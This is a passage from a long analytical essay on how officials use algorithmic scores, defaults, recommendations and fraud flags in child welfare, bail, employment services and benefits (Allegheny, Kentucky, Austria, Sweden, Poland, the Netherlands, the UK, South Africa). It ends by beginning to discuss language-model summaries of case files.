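An override rate doesn't show how much the default influences staff, because they would have investigated many of these families anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out which referrals from before the tool existed would have received the label. Staff had screened in 58% of those, and they screened in 71% of comparable referrals after the tool was introduced. The share they closed fell from 42% to 29%. By that estimate, the tool changed the outcome in roughly three in ten cases that staff would otherwise have closed.

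This is about as close as the Allegheny data come to a rate of deference, and it is only a rough guide. The calculation is sound only if the referrals were otherwise alike before and after August 2016, and it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the label or the default. Some of the 13 extra investigations may also have come from screeners who reread the file and changed their minds for good reasons.

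Staff still screened in around 45% of referrals overall, probably because the agency was already investigating as many families as it had staff for. Investigating more families with high scores therefore meant investigating fewer with lower scores. A default for the highest scores is likely to affect families whose scores are too low to trigger it.

Overriding an algorithm does not always improve the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. Staff at a welfare agency might do better or worse than these judges, but the agency can't tell which from the number of overrides.

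In interviews, Allegheny's staff gave mixed accounts of how free they felt to disagree with the tool. Allegheny County DHS reports that some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues (2022) they felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to take on the extra work of disagreeing. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. Despite training, they had little understanding of how the tool calculated its scores, and some reran it with slightly altered details to try to find out.

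Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021, and heard more confident accounts. One supervisor said, "we're not making a decision based on what the computer says". They also watched a screener depart from the low-risk protocol. A mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine, and the agency had received a similar report before. The screener thought the case was too serious to close and said they would screen it in. Supervisors have the authority to override, while screeners have to make the case for an override, which may be why some felt freer than others. What workers tell researchers about their independence is weaker evidence than what they do when the tool is wrong.

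### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, some scores were wrong because a database fault returned zeros for values that were not zero, leaving the model with an incomplete history. If such a fault had erased his sister's stay in foster care, Leo's estimated risk would have fallen from 14% to about 4%. His screener would have seen a much lower score but could still have found the stay by opening the file.

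De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what staff saw. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. The rest created a natural experiment, which would have been unethical to set up deliberately, because staff made real decisions about children while seeing false information.

Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Referrals that should have had the mandatory label went to investigation about equally often whatever score was displayed, even one more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had picked the right families. In the same range, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated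 score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear correction only in the top band, where staff screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. So staff caught some of the errors, but more than half of the wrongly labelled families still got an investigation. The label did not necessarily mislead staff in all of those cases, since the phone call alone may have justified a visit to many of the families.

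De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff recovered from so many errors because they could look up the correct records and had all learned to screen referrals before the tool existed. A screener who starts today has no such experience. The screen also showed no reasons for the score. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, or the list might have looked complete and discouraged staff from opening the file.

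The fault also provides evidence about only one kind of error. A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from accurate data, so agreement with it shows that staff could make up for missing history. It doesn't show that they could tell when a score from accurate data was misleading about a particular family, which is harder because no file contains the right answer.

### Racial gaps, with people and with the default

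Two of the Allegheny studies made different comparisons, which helps explain why their findings seem to conflict on whether discretion helps or harms Black families.

Cheng and colleagues compared staff who used the tool with a hypothetical agency that automatically investigated every referral scoring 15 or more. The county has never worked that way, but some critics fear it might.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
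|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, cut-off of 15 (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The 15 cut-off produces nearly the largest gap of any tested, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20. Staff screened out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of white children against the imaginary rule. They also screened in about 13% of Black children and 20% of white children whom the rule would have screened out.

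The interviews offer a likely reason. Most staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little, and they adjusted for it. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so this adjustment would narrow the gap even if nobody thought about race. Five screeners said they did consider race, because they believed people report Black families more readily.

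Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019 to study what changed when the county introduced the tool and its default together. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral that involved a Black child, and the tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the highest scores, where the default usually applies, it cut the gap by 6.0 points, or 65%. That reduction lasted, but the reduction across all referrals partly wore off. The county's 2024 summary gives a higher figure of 83% for the highest-risk referrals, which comes from a 2023 draft of the same study.

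Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default probably caused much of the improvement. The pattern is consistent with this, but the score and the default were introduced in the same month, so the study can't separate their effects. It also sorts families by a later version of the score, which doesn't exactly match the label staff saw at the time.

Both findings can be true. The racial gap was smaller when staff used the tool than when staff or the tool decided alone. Staff seem to have corrected for the tool's heavy reliance on a family's past, while the default brought the most erratic screeners' decisions closer to their colleagues'. Among 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch, the racial gap varied much less from one screener to another afterwards.

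A smaller gap isn't necessarily good for children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at mistakes. They counted a decision to screen out as a miss if a child entered foster care within six months. Misses fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families, mostly among the highest scores, which suggests that the default led staff to investigate high-risk white families they used to overlook. Among those same scores, more investigations were not followed by a foster care placement within six months. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the visits helped the families. Fewer of the investigations ended without a confirmed allegation, so the extra visits were not obviously pointless.

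### The same prediction with a recommendation added

Kentucky's bail courts allow a cleaner comparison than Allegheny does. An algorithm there gives each defendant points, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes how the state turned them into labels between 2011 and 2013. A total of 0 to 5 was "low risk", 6 to 13 "moderate risk" and 14 to 24 "high risk". According to the abstract of a talk in the University of Minnesota's *ISyE Seminar Series*, the recommendations given to judges changed at one point while the algorithm's predictions did not, so any resulting change in the judges' decisions must have come from the recommendations.

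Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so Albright looks to their incentives for an explanation. Judges who release someone against advice, or without any, take the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas following a recommendation protects them from blame.

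A supervisor in Allegheny County is in much the same position. If they screen out a "high-risk protocol" referral and the child is later hurt, the record will show that they overrode the system, whereas few people will ask why they accepted the default if the investigation finds nothing. Training staff to understand the score will not remove the pressure to accept the default, because that pressure comes from the consequences they might face.

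In slides from an earlier version of the work, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Allegheny's default, by contrast, seems to have narrowed a racial gap. The effect of a recommendation on fairness may therefore depend on whether it is for leniency or intervention, and on who feels safe ignoring it.

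### "Call for police help" or "flagged for risk of violence"

Neither Allegheny nor Kentucky tested wording alone. The closest controlled test is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), which gave people the same model's judgement either as advice or as a description.

The 954 participants, recruited online in 2021, included 438 clinicians and 516 people with no relevant expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The software randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

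One group of 210 people decided without any AI. The others saw output from a language model that Adam and colleagues had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. The prescriptive version gave a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The descriptive version showed a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the output indicated medical help, the prescriptive version recommended it and the descriptive version showed no flag.

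Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police if the man was African-American rather than white, and 1.49 times the odds if he was Muslim. For the non-experts, these ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. Neither group showed detectable bias when the same model gave descriptive flags instead.

Adam and colleagues then used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the output itself influenced people's decisions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds ratio divides the odds of calling the police when the model favoured it by the odds when the model did not. A ratio of 1 means the output made no difference.

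| Participants and model | Prescriptive: "you should call for police help" | Descriptive: "flagged for risk of violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |

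The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Suppose that people would call the police in 30% of cases when the model did not favour it, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.82 gives odds of 1.21, or a probability of 55%. Advice from the biased model would therefore raise a clinician's rate of calling the police from 30% to 55%, and a non-expert's to 62%. With the flag, the rates would be about 27% and 30%, which is no real change.

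Spelling out the action changed participants' decisions, but the flag had surprisingly little effect. The participants knew that a risk of violence was the one reason to call the police, so anyone who believed the flag had a reason to act on it.

Descriptive wording also weakened the unbiased model's influence, from 2.74 to 1.57 for clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 for non-experts (bottom half of the table). In the example above, a non-expert would go from 30% to only 34% after a flag, and the interval for that effect includes no effect. The drop for clinicians is less certain and could be chance. Staff at an agency with a good model might therefore ignore it once it no longer recommends an action. Adam and colleagues measured influence and bias but did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so we don't know how many good decisions would be lost as a result.

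Ideally, a description would help people follow good output and ignore bad output. The clinicians' results hint at this, since they responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. Adam and colleagues' explanation is that the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians may have found them unreasonable. The non-experts largely ignored both models' flags, so for them descriptive wording protected against the biased model only by reducing the influence of both.

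The finding about adherence is more certain than the finding about bias. When clinicians saw the biased model's flags, the interval for the African-American comparison ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with prescriptive advice. The flags may therefore have removed the bias or left much of it in place. The experiment may also have missed bias that participants already had, because the summaries stated race outright and participants could guard against it.

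A welfare agency should apply this experiment's findings with some care. Participants made eight quick choices about strangers in crisis, without a case file, colleagues or a supervisor. The model was GPT-2, already old at the time, and participants saw its output as a single short sentence, not a score or a report. Adam and colleagues note that risk scores resemble their flags, because both indicate a risk without naming an action, but they didn't test scores. The two conditions also differed in more than phrasing, because whenever the model favoured medical help, one group saw a recommendation and the other saw nothing.

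Allegheny's screen mixes the two conditions. "High-risk protocol" is a description, much like the flag that people ignored, but it comes with a preselected action and an approval step, and staff changed their decisions. Rewording the label would probably have little effect as long as the preselected action and the approval step remained.

### Values inside a description

Some philosophers doubt that a descriptive output leaves the decision to the official. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that a decision belongs to someone to the extent that it reflects their own value judgements. A recommendation threatens that ownership because somebody else has already chosen the aim and weighed the costs. Zeiser argues that descriptive output threatens it too, because the model's developers must first choose what to predict, which data to trust and what to count as fair treatment of different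 groups. An official who relies on the result takes on those choices, usually without knowing what they were.

Allegheny's screen showed a number without recommending an action, but someone still had to decide which risks it should show. The first version of the tool predicted two outcomes, a child's removal from home and a new referral to the hotline, and displayed whichever score was higher. The county later dropped the second outcome because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A score of 16 in 2017 may therefore have meant that someone was likely to call the hotline about the family again. The tool also errs on the side of alarm by displaying the highest-scoring child's score rather than, for example, the average.

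No score is neutral, as the objection says, but the form of the output still makes a difference. Leo's screener has to decide how much risk justifies a visit when shown a score of 17, but not when "screen in" is preselected. Zeiser accepts that ownership comes in degrees and that people can't avoid relying on other people's judgements. A social worker who reads a doctor's letter relies on the doctor's judgement but can usually ask the doctor about it, whereas many of the choices behind a model are informal and nobody wrote them down.

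The experiment by Adam and colleagues can't settle this argument, because it measured whether people departed from the output, while Zeiser is concerned with whose values the decision reflects. An official might override flags every day without ever asking why the model flags debt and not isolation. Another might accept every default because they know the cut-off, understand the reasons for it and would have chosen it themselves. On Zeiser's account, the second official has the better claim to own the decision.

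A recommendation that states its grounds ("the county investigates when the chance of removal is above 14%") lets the official see the value judgement and object to it. A bare description such as "high risk" contains a similar judgement but hides it. Officials may therefore find the description harder to argue with in practice, even though people in an experiment resist descriptions more easily than recommendations.

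Zeiser suggests letting officials see and endorse a tool's values, or adjust them to their own. Adjusting them suits a doctor and patient better than a welfare agency, which can't have each screener setting a personal threshold for investigating families. Letting officials see and endorse the values is more practical. Allegheny County DHS has said that it may replace the single score with several, each for a different outcome. A screener might then see that Leo's family has a high chance of another referral and a low chance of removal, and would have to decide which of those matters. That would return a choice to staff that the developers now make for them. Staff may not take it up, though, since the Douglas County teams had percentages on the screen and never mentioned them.

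## Categories, flags and automatic verdicts in job-seeker support and benefits

Allegheny's supervisors can override a default, and often do. Employment and benefit offices elsewhere have run systems that leave officials anything from considerable freedom to none. Austrian advisers could change the category the software assigned, while South Africans have lost a grant because of a bank deposit that no official looked at. Fraud flags fall in between, because officials still reach the verdict but no longer choose whom to suspect.

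### Austria: a category that advisers could correct

Austria's Public Employment Service began piloting its algorithm, AMAS, at the end of 2018. It estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work from nine kinds of information, including age, gender, health, care responsibilities and the regional job market, then classed their prospects as high, medium or low. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with high prospects got quick job placement and those with medium prospects got intensive support of every kind. People with low prospects kept 90–95% of the support but lost access to expensive specialised training.

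On paper, the advisers were well equipped to question the model's category. They saw a computer-generated explanation with it, and each regional office had a colleague who could check a result that looked implausible. They had to interview jobseekers before assessing them. If they corrected the category, the software could not change it back. They were trained to look for information the model lacked, such as debts, housing problems, motivation and the details of a person's qualifications, which the model reduced to three levels of education.

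It is much less clear how often advisers corrected the categories. The service had the figures, because it tracked corrections so that managers could spot advisers who accepted every category, but PPC Land's account of the court case doesn't include a correction rate.

That gap matters because the case was about whether the advisers really decided. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, partly on the ground that it made automated decisions of a kind that EU data-protection law restricts. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court, the authority conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But it argued that the guidelines did not bind the service, that nobody could review whether staff followed them, and that some decisions might in practice rest on the profile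 alone.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service in December 2020. The higher court overturned that judgment three years later and ordered a fresh review. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service again. Citing the interviews, the training and the monitoring, it held that advisers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value. It also found no sign that they would treat the value as decisive despite their instructions.

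This is a reasonable judgment about a procedure, but it is weak evidence about behaviour, because an adviser can be fully entitled to correct a category and rarely do so. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) presents the ruling as support for the tool's continued use, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all the AMAS data after the ban and has abandoned the project. The deleted data probably included the record of corrections, so it may now be impossible to find out how often advisers made them.

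### Sweden: a recommendation that caseworkers often refused

Swedish caseworkers get less information than the Austrians did, but researchers know far more about how they use it. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 Swedish caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022.

A jobseeker registers online and books a remote meeting. Software turns 26 facts into a score between 0 and 1. Some facts come from the jobseeker, some come from the employment service's records, and some describe the postcode. The score is the predicted chance of a full-time job within six months plus the predicted chance of a part-time one. People who score above a cut-off get the recommendation "independent search", and those below it get one for a programme, which can be job-search assistance from a private company or more intensive support such as training.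 The cut-off rises once someone has been out of work for several months, so the same score can later produce a different recommendation.

The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score. After interviewing the jobseeker, the caseworker can correct the facts and run the software again, or decide against the recommendation. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to put someone into job-search assistance against the recommendation, but only had to record a reason for taking someone out of it.

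The model classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the service replaced it with a new version in April 2023. One problem was incomplete training data. A manual check found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or course missing from the register.

Caseworkers departed from the software's recommendation in 13.5% of cases overall, but the rate was 9.3% when it recommended independent search and 53.7% when it recommended a programme. An auditor who saw only the overall rate could miss that caseworkers rejected most recommendations to spend money on someone.

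Some of those rejections may not reflect what caseworkers decided. The service's data doesn't record their decisions, so Rambjer inferred them, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker agreed that someone needed intensive support but the programme began in the fourth month, the case would count as a rejection.

The recorded reasons cover only departures from job-search assistance. The most common, in 1,164 cases, was that the person already had some work or was about to start a job. Caseworkers cited good job prospects in 502 cases. In another 448, the person sat on a company's board and so did not qualify, and in 195 the jobseeker had declined the programme. Most of these departures occurred because the caseworker had learned something in the meeting that was unavailable to the software or had applied an eligibility rule, rather than because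 the caseworker disagreed with the prediction.

### What Swedish discretion added and what it cost

Whether the departures did any good depends on what the programmes are for. The Swedish government wants them to reach the people most at risk of long-term unemployment, and also wants them to get as many people as possible into work. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

α × (chance of staying unemployed without help) + (1 − α) × (gain in the chance of a job from the programme)

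where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on need. Take two invented jobseekers. Amina has a 20% chance of finding work alone and a 22% chance with a programme. Björn has a 50% chance alone and 65% with the programme. Amina's need is greater, but Björn gains far more. With these numbers, Amina should get the place if α is above about 0.3, and Björn should get it if α is lower.

The software cannot make this choice, because it predicts only a person's chance of finding work without help. Its ranking serves both aims only if programmes always help people with worse prospects more, and Rambjer doubts that this is true of everyone. A caseworker could therefore, in principle, improve on even a perfect prediction by noticing who would benefit from a programme.

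In practice they did not. Rambjer could test this because jobseekers choose a time slot rather than a caseworker. They therefore meet caseworkers almost at random, and caseworkers with different habits see similar people.

The test of need is based on the people each caseworker left to search alone. If the caseworker chose them well, many should find full-time work within six months. It is hard to tell how well the software would have chosen the same number of people, because nobody knows how those sent to programmes would have fared without one. To estimate how many people above a given score would have found work unaided, Rambjer compares caseworkers who left more or fewer of them to search alone and extends the trend to an imaginary caseworker who left them all.

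By this measure the caseworkers did worse than the software. The employment rate among people they left alone was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the software. The paper is inconsistent about whether caseworkers beat random assignment. One sentence puts them half a point below it, while the table puts them half a point above. The table is probably right, since it also shows the software 1.8 points above random assignment, and subtracting the caseworkers' 1.3-point shortfall leaves half a point.

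In the same table, the raw score, without the cut-offs that change with time out of work, would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points. The service's own cut-offs removed about one point of that advantage, nearly as much as the caseworkers' departures did. An agency that blames its staff for making predictions less accurate should also check how much accuracy was lost through the cut-offs it applied before staff saw the result.

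The departures also reduced total employment. If a caseworker departed from the recommendation at the average rate, the share of their jobseekers in full-time work after six months would be 1.4 percentage points lower than if they had never departed from it. After twelve months the estimated loss was smaller and could be due to chance, although cumulative earnings were still about 3% lower. Programmes take time away from job-hunting, and training may improve employment only after the year that Rambjer could follow, so the long-run loss could be smaller still, or there could be a gain.

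These findings don't make a good case for banning departures from the recommendations. The estimates average over all departures, and when Rambjer separated the two directions, the results were too imprecise to show which did the harm. A caseworker who followed every recommendation would also send people to a CV-writing course when they were due to start a job the following week.

It is also unclear why the caseworkers did worse. Rambjer suspects that they were pursuing other aims and not simply misjudging people, because jobseekers they released for their good prospects had an employment rate 6.8 percentage points above average. This support is thin, because a second table, covering 69 such cases, shows an employment rate of 35% for jobseekers released by one group of caseworkers and 56% for those released by another. Neither rate is clearly above the average of 55.6%.

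Caseworkers changed who got help. The software recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, which by Rambjer's measure was a larger gap than the groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers left the immigrants' share almost unchanged, at 15.3%, and nearly doubled the share for people born in Sweden, to 12.7%. Rambjer describes the software as biased in favour of immigrants, which assumes that a programme is a benefit. A programme may feel more like a burden to someone who would rather look for work alone and risks a sanction for refusing. Departures from the software's recommendations seemed to lower employment among people born in Sweden and not among immigrants, but the estimate for immigrants is so uncertain that the effects could be the same.

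All these caseworkers saw the recommendation, so the study cannot measure deference, but it shows that caseworkers can resist software recommendations on a large scale. Rambjer mentions an earlier randomised pilot by Behncke and colleagues in which caseworkers followed a targeting tool so seldom that it had no detectable effect on employment.

### Poland: one change in about 170

Polish clerks rarely overrode the software that profiled unemployed people. From 2014, they interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers, and the software assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could get, and people whom the software placed furthest from the job market had few options. Clerks could change a profile they disagreed with. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported from labour ministry figures that they did so in 0.58%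 of cases.

Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, attributed the rarity of overrides to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons are plausible, and the Polish system is the closest example in employment services of advice becoming a verdict. But the 0.58% figure shows only that clerks rarely used the official route for disagreeing, not how often they deferred to the computer. Some clerks must have agreed with the profile, and others could have adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, which would not have been recorded as an override.

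Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the offices could use. The ruling therefore did not settle whether clerks who change one profile in 170 are making the decisions themselves.

### Flags that come without reasons

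The software in these employment offices at least recommended a kind of help to officials, whereas a fraud flag marks a case as suspicious, often without showing what raised the suspicion.

Leo's mother has received income support since 2022. Suppose that software flags her claim and the reviewer sees only the flag. The reviewer can look for a reason for the flag by going through her bank statements, rent and household until something looks wrong, or can assume that a reason exists and start to see an ordinary gap in the paperwork as concealment.

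In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 50 contain an error. Software flags 150 claims, including 30 of those 50. This is far better than picking at random, but 120 of the flagged claims are correct. A reviewer who assumes that every flagged claim contains an error will be wrong about four in five of them, and the errors in the rest may be innocent.

Searching is better, but it can make the flags seem more accurate than they are. Anyone who looks long enough through a poor family's finances will find some irregularity, such as a birthday transfer from a grandmother or a change of hours reported a week late. If reviewers search only the flagged claims, they will find irregularities only there. Telling reviewers why a claim was flagged would limit the search. For example, a reviewer who knew that tax records showed wages missing from the claim could compare the wages in both and close the case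 if they matched.

A third possibility is to ignore the flag, as most participants did in the crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues. A benefit reviewer who must check every flagged claim cannot do this.

The Dutch government's SyRI system produced flags of this kind. It combined records from several public bodies, such as tax, benefit and housing data, usually for people in particular neighbourhoods, and compared them with a model of fraud risk. If someone matched the model and government analysts agreed the match was worth pursuing, the system generated a "risk report". The term is misleading because the report was a flag, like the red mark beside Leo's name. It identified a person as deserving investigation but did not explain what they had done.

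The Hague District Court struck down the law behind SyRI in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour, so neither the court nor the people in the data could check how it selected anyone. That secrecy is a strong objection to the system, but the court did not study how many investigators assumed the risk reports were right before they began investigating.

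Amsterdam later tried to improve on such flags with Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics to pick out social assistance applications for investigation. The developers excluded nationality and gender and chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. When they found that it wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, they adjusted it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in 2025 that in a live pilot in 2023 the model did no better than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and the city abandoned it.

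A breakdown like Smart Check's is more than SyRI offered, but it would only partly solve the reviewer's problem. Suppose it shows that three changes of address raised an applicant's score. This explains the calculation but gives the investigator nothing to put to the applicant, because moving house three times is not an offence or even an error. The investigator still has to look for one, and may now assume the moves were suspicious.

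The largest of these programmes is Targeted Case Review, in which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The DWP uses a model to help choose which claims to check. It has carried out 1.15 million reviews since August 2022 and saved £581 million, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary committee's February report. That is a saving of about £505 per review. The department plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the programme.

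An average of £505 could mean that most reviews find a modest error, or that most find nothing and a few find a great deal. These are very different situations for the families under review. It also remains unclear whether reviewers know why they have received a particular claim. Knowing this would tell us more than any other single fact about how much the model shapes their work.

One good reason to tell them is that officials' mistakes led to £1.0 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25, according to the same summary. If reviewers assume that a flag means dishonesty, they will sometimes blame a claimant for the government's error. They will also miss people who should be getting more if they search only for overpayments.

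The evidence that officials in benefit offices behave as this account predicts is anecdotal at best, because none of these systems gave some reviewers a flag with its reason and others the flag alone. The closest observations come from other work. Douglas County's child-protection teams saw a score without reasons and wrongly assumed that the model had access to criminal records. The Swedish caseworkers had to talk to the person before deciding, and their recorded reasons suggest that many of them searched and found substantive information. A compulsory conversation may protect people better than an explanation on the screen, but this is only a guess, because the two groups differed in many other ways.

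### South Africa: when a bank deposit settles the claim

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks each against government databases and the applicant's bank account. Applicants do not qualify if the check finds more than R624 coming in during a month. This decision involves no risk score or prediction, and no official considers the case first.

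The automated bank check registers the amount of a deposit but not its purpose. Take an invented applicant with no income, whose sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for the sister's children. A reviewer who saw the deposit could ask what it was for. Under the automated check, because she received more than R624, the rules in effect treat the money as hers to live on. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives loans and money held for someone else as examples of deposits that should not have counted. Under rules from April 2022, the bank check also overrode the databases whenever the two conflicted.

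Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Gaffley links the fall to the new digital process, but that can only be part of the explanation. The North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) shows that the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 in the same rules. A legal settlement later raised it to R624. Nobody can tell from the totals how many people the lower limit excluded and how many the checks wrongly rejected.

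The available error rates come from the organisations that took the government to court. They cited a 2021 research report which estimated that 4.5 million of the 13 million people entitled to the grant (35%) were wrongly rejected. That estimate relied on officials' remarks about unemployment data that was one to two years out of date, and it predates the 2022 rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in August 2026 the same organisations put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals fail.

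The 99% failure rate on appeal is little evidence that the original decisions were right. It would be stronger evidence in most systems, but here the regulations barred applicants from submitting anything that the agency had not already received. An independent tribunal heard the appeals, so people were involved at that stage, but the woman with the R700 deposit could not send a letter from her sister. A tribunal member would see the same deposit and have no basis for a different conclusion.

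The grant is huge and money is short, and the National Treasury argued that no other method could verify people's means as reliably as the bank check. Without it, the Treasury said, the grant would in effect go to everyone who applied. It also argued that a wider appeal could correct any wrongful exclusions. The government's lawyers conceded in court that the existing appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence.

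Both sides accepted that a person should be able to hear the applicant's explanation, but they disagreed about whether this had to happen before the rejection or could wait until afterwards. Waiting is cheaper but puts the work on applicants, many of whom have no smartphone or internet access. Hearing explanations afterwards would also need a lot of staff. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and 8.3 million succeeded. If a tenth of the others had appealed, staff would have had to read 570,000 explanations.

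In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the government. It accepted that public money needs safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the provisions struck down included online-only applications, the database checks and the bar on new evidence. Gaffley adds the automated bank verification. The court also found that appeals repeated the same flawed checks, according to allAfrica.

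The North Gauteng High Court gave the government permission to appeal against the whole ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether the online system shuts out people without phones or digital skills (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Three months later, the court had still not given its judgment. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, and the policy meant to replace it is waiting for the appeal judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

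## Asking a language model for a written report or a number

South Africa's automated bank check can register a deposit of R700 but can't process a letter explaining what the money was for. A language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, could process the letter. An agency can give it the letter, the bank statement and the rest of the file, and ask for a page about the applicant or a number, such as the chance that a claim contains an error. The model produces both the page and the number one piece of text at a time, but they go wrong in different ways.

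### From a case file to a page

At the large Canadian child-welfare agency studied in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, a family had an average of 73 case notes of about 250 words each. Reading all of them, roughly 18,000 words, would take more than an hour, while Douglas County's teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. A 250-word summary of such a file leaves out more than 98% of it, so summarising is mostly deciding what to drop.

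Some systems give the model the whole file. Others search it first. The software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with a query and compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the query's list and b is the passage's. A value near 1 means the query and the passage are about much the same thing. Only the passages with the highest values go to the language model.

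Leo's file might contain the entries below. The entries and the similarity values are invented, and the query is "signs that Leo is neglected".

| When | Entry | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mother goes into hospital with depression. Leo's sister spends four months in foster care, then returns home | 0.61 |
| 2021 | Neighbour reports shouting. Staff screen out the referral | 0.58 |
| 2023 | School reports dirty clothes. Investigators visit twice, see food in the kitchen and a broken washing machine, and find no neglect | 0.74 |
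| 2023 | Mother attends one of three voluntary follow-up appointments | 0.55 |
| Last month | Mother starts an evening job. Grandmother minds the children | 0.37 |
| Two weeks ago | Grandmother goes into hospital | 0.22 |
| Last week | Mother asks the school for a free breakfast place | 0.33 |
| Today | School nurse reports that Leo came to school hungry three times in a fortnight and says he was alone at home on two evenings | 0.79 |

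If the software keeps the five closest passages, the model might write this:

> Leo has come to school hungry three times in a fortnight and says he was alone at home on two evenings. This is the third referral about the family since 2021. His sister spent four months in foster care in 2020. After an investigation in 2023, his mother missed two of three follow-up appointments.

With the whole file and a request to explain the family's present situation, it might write this instead:

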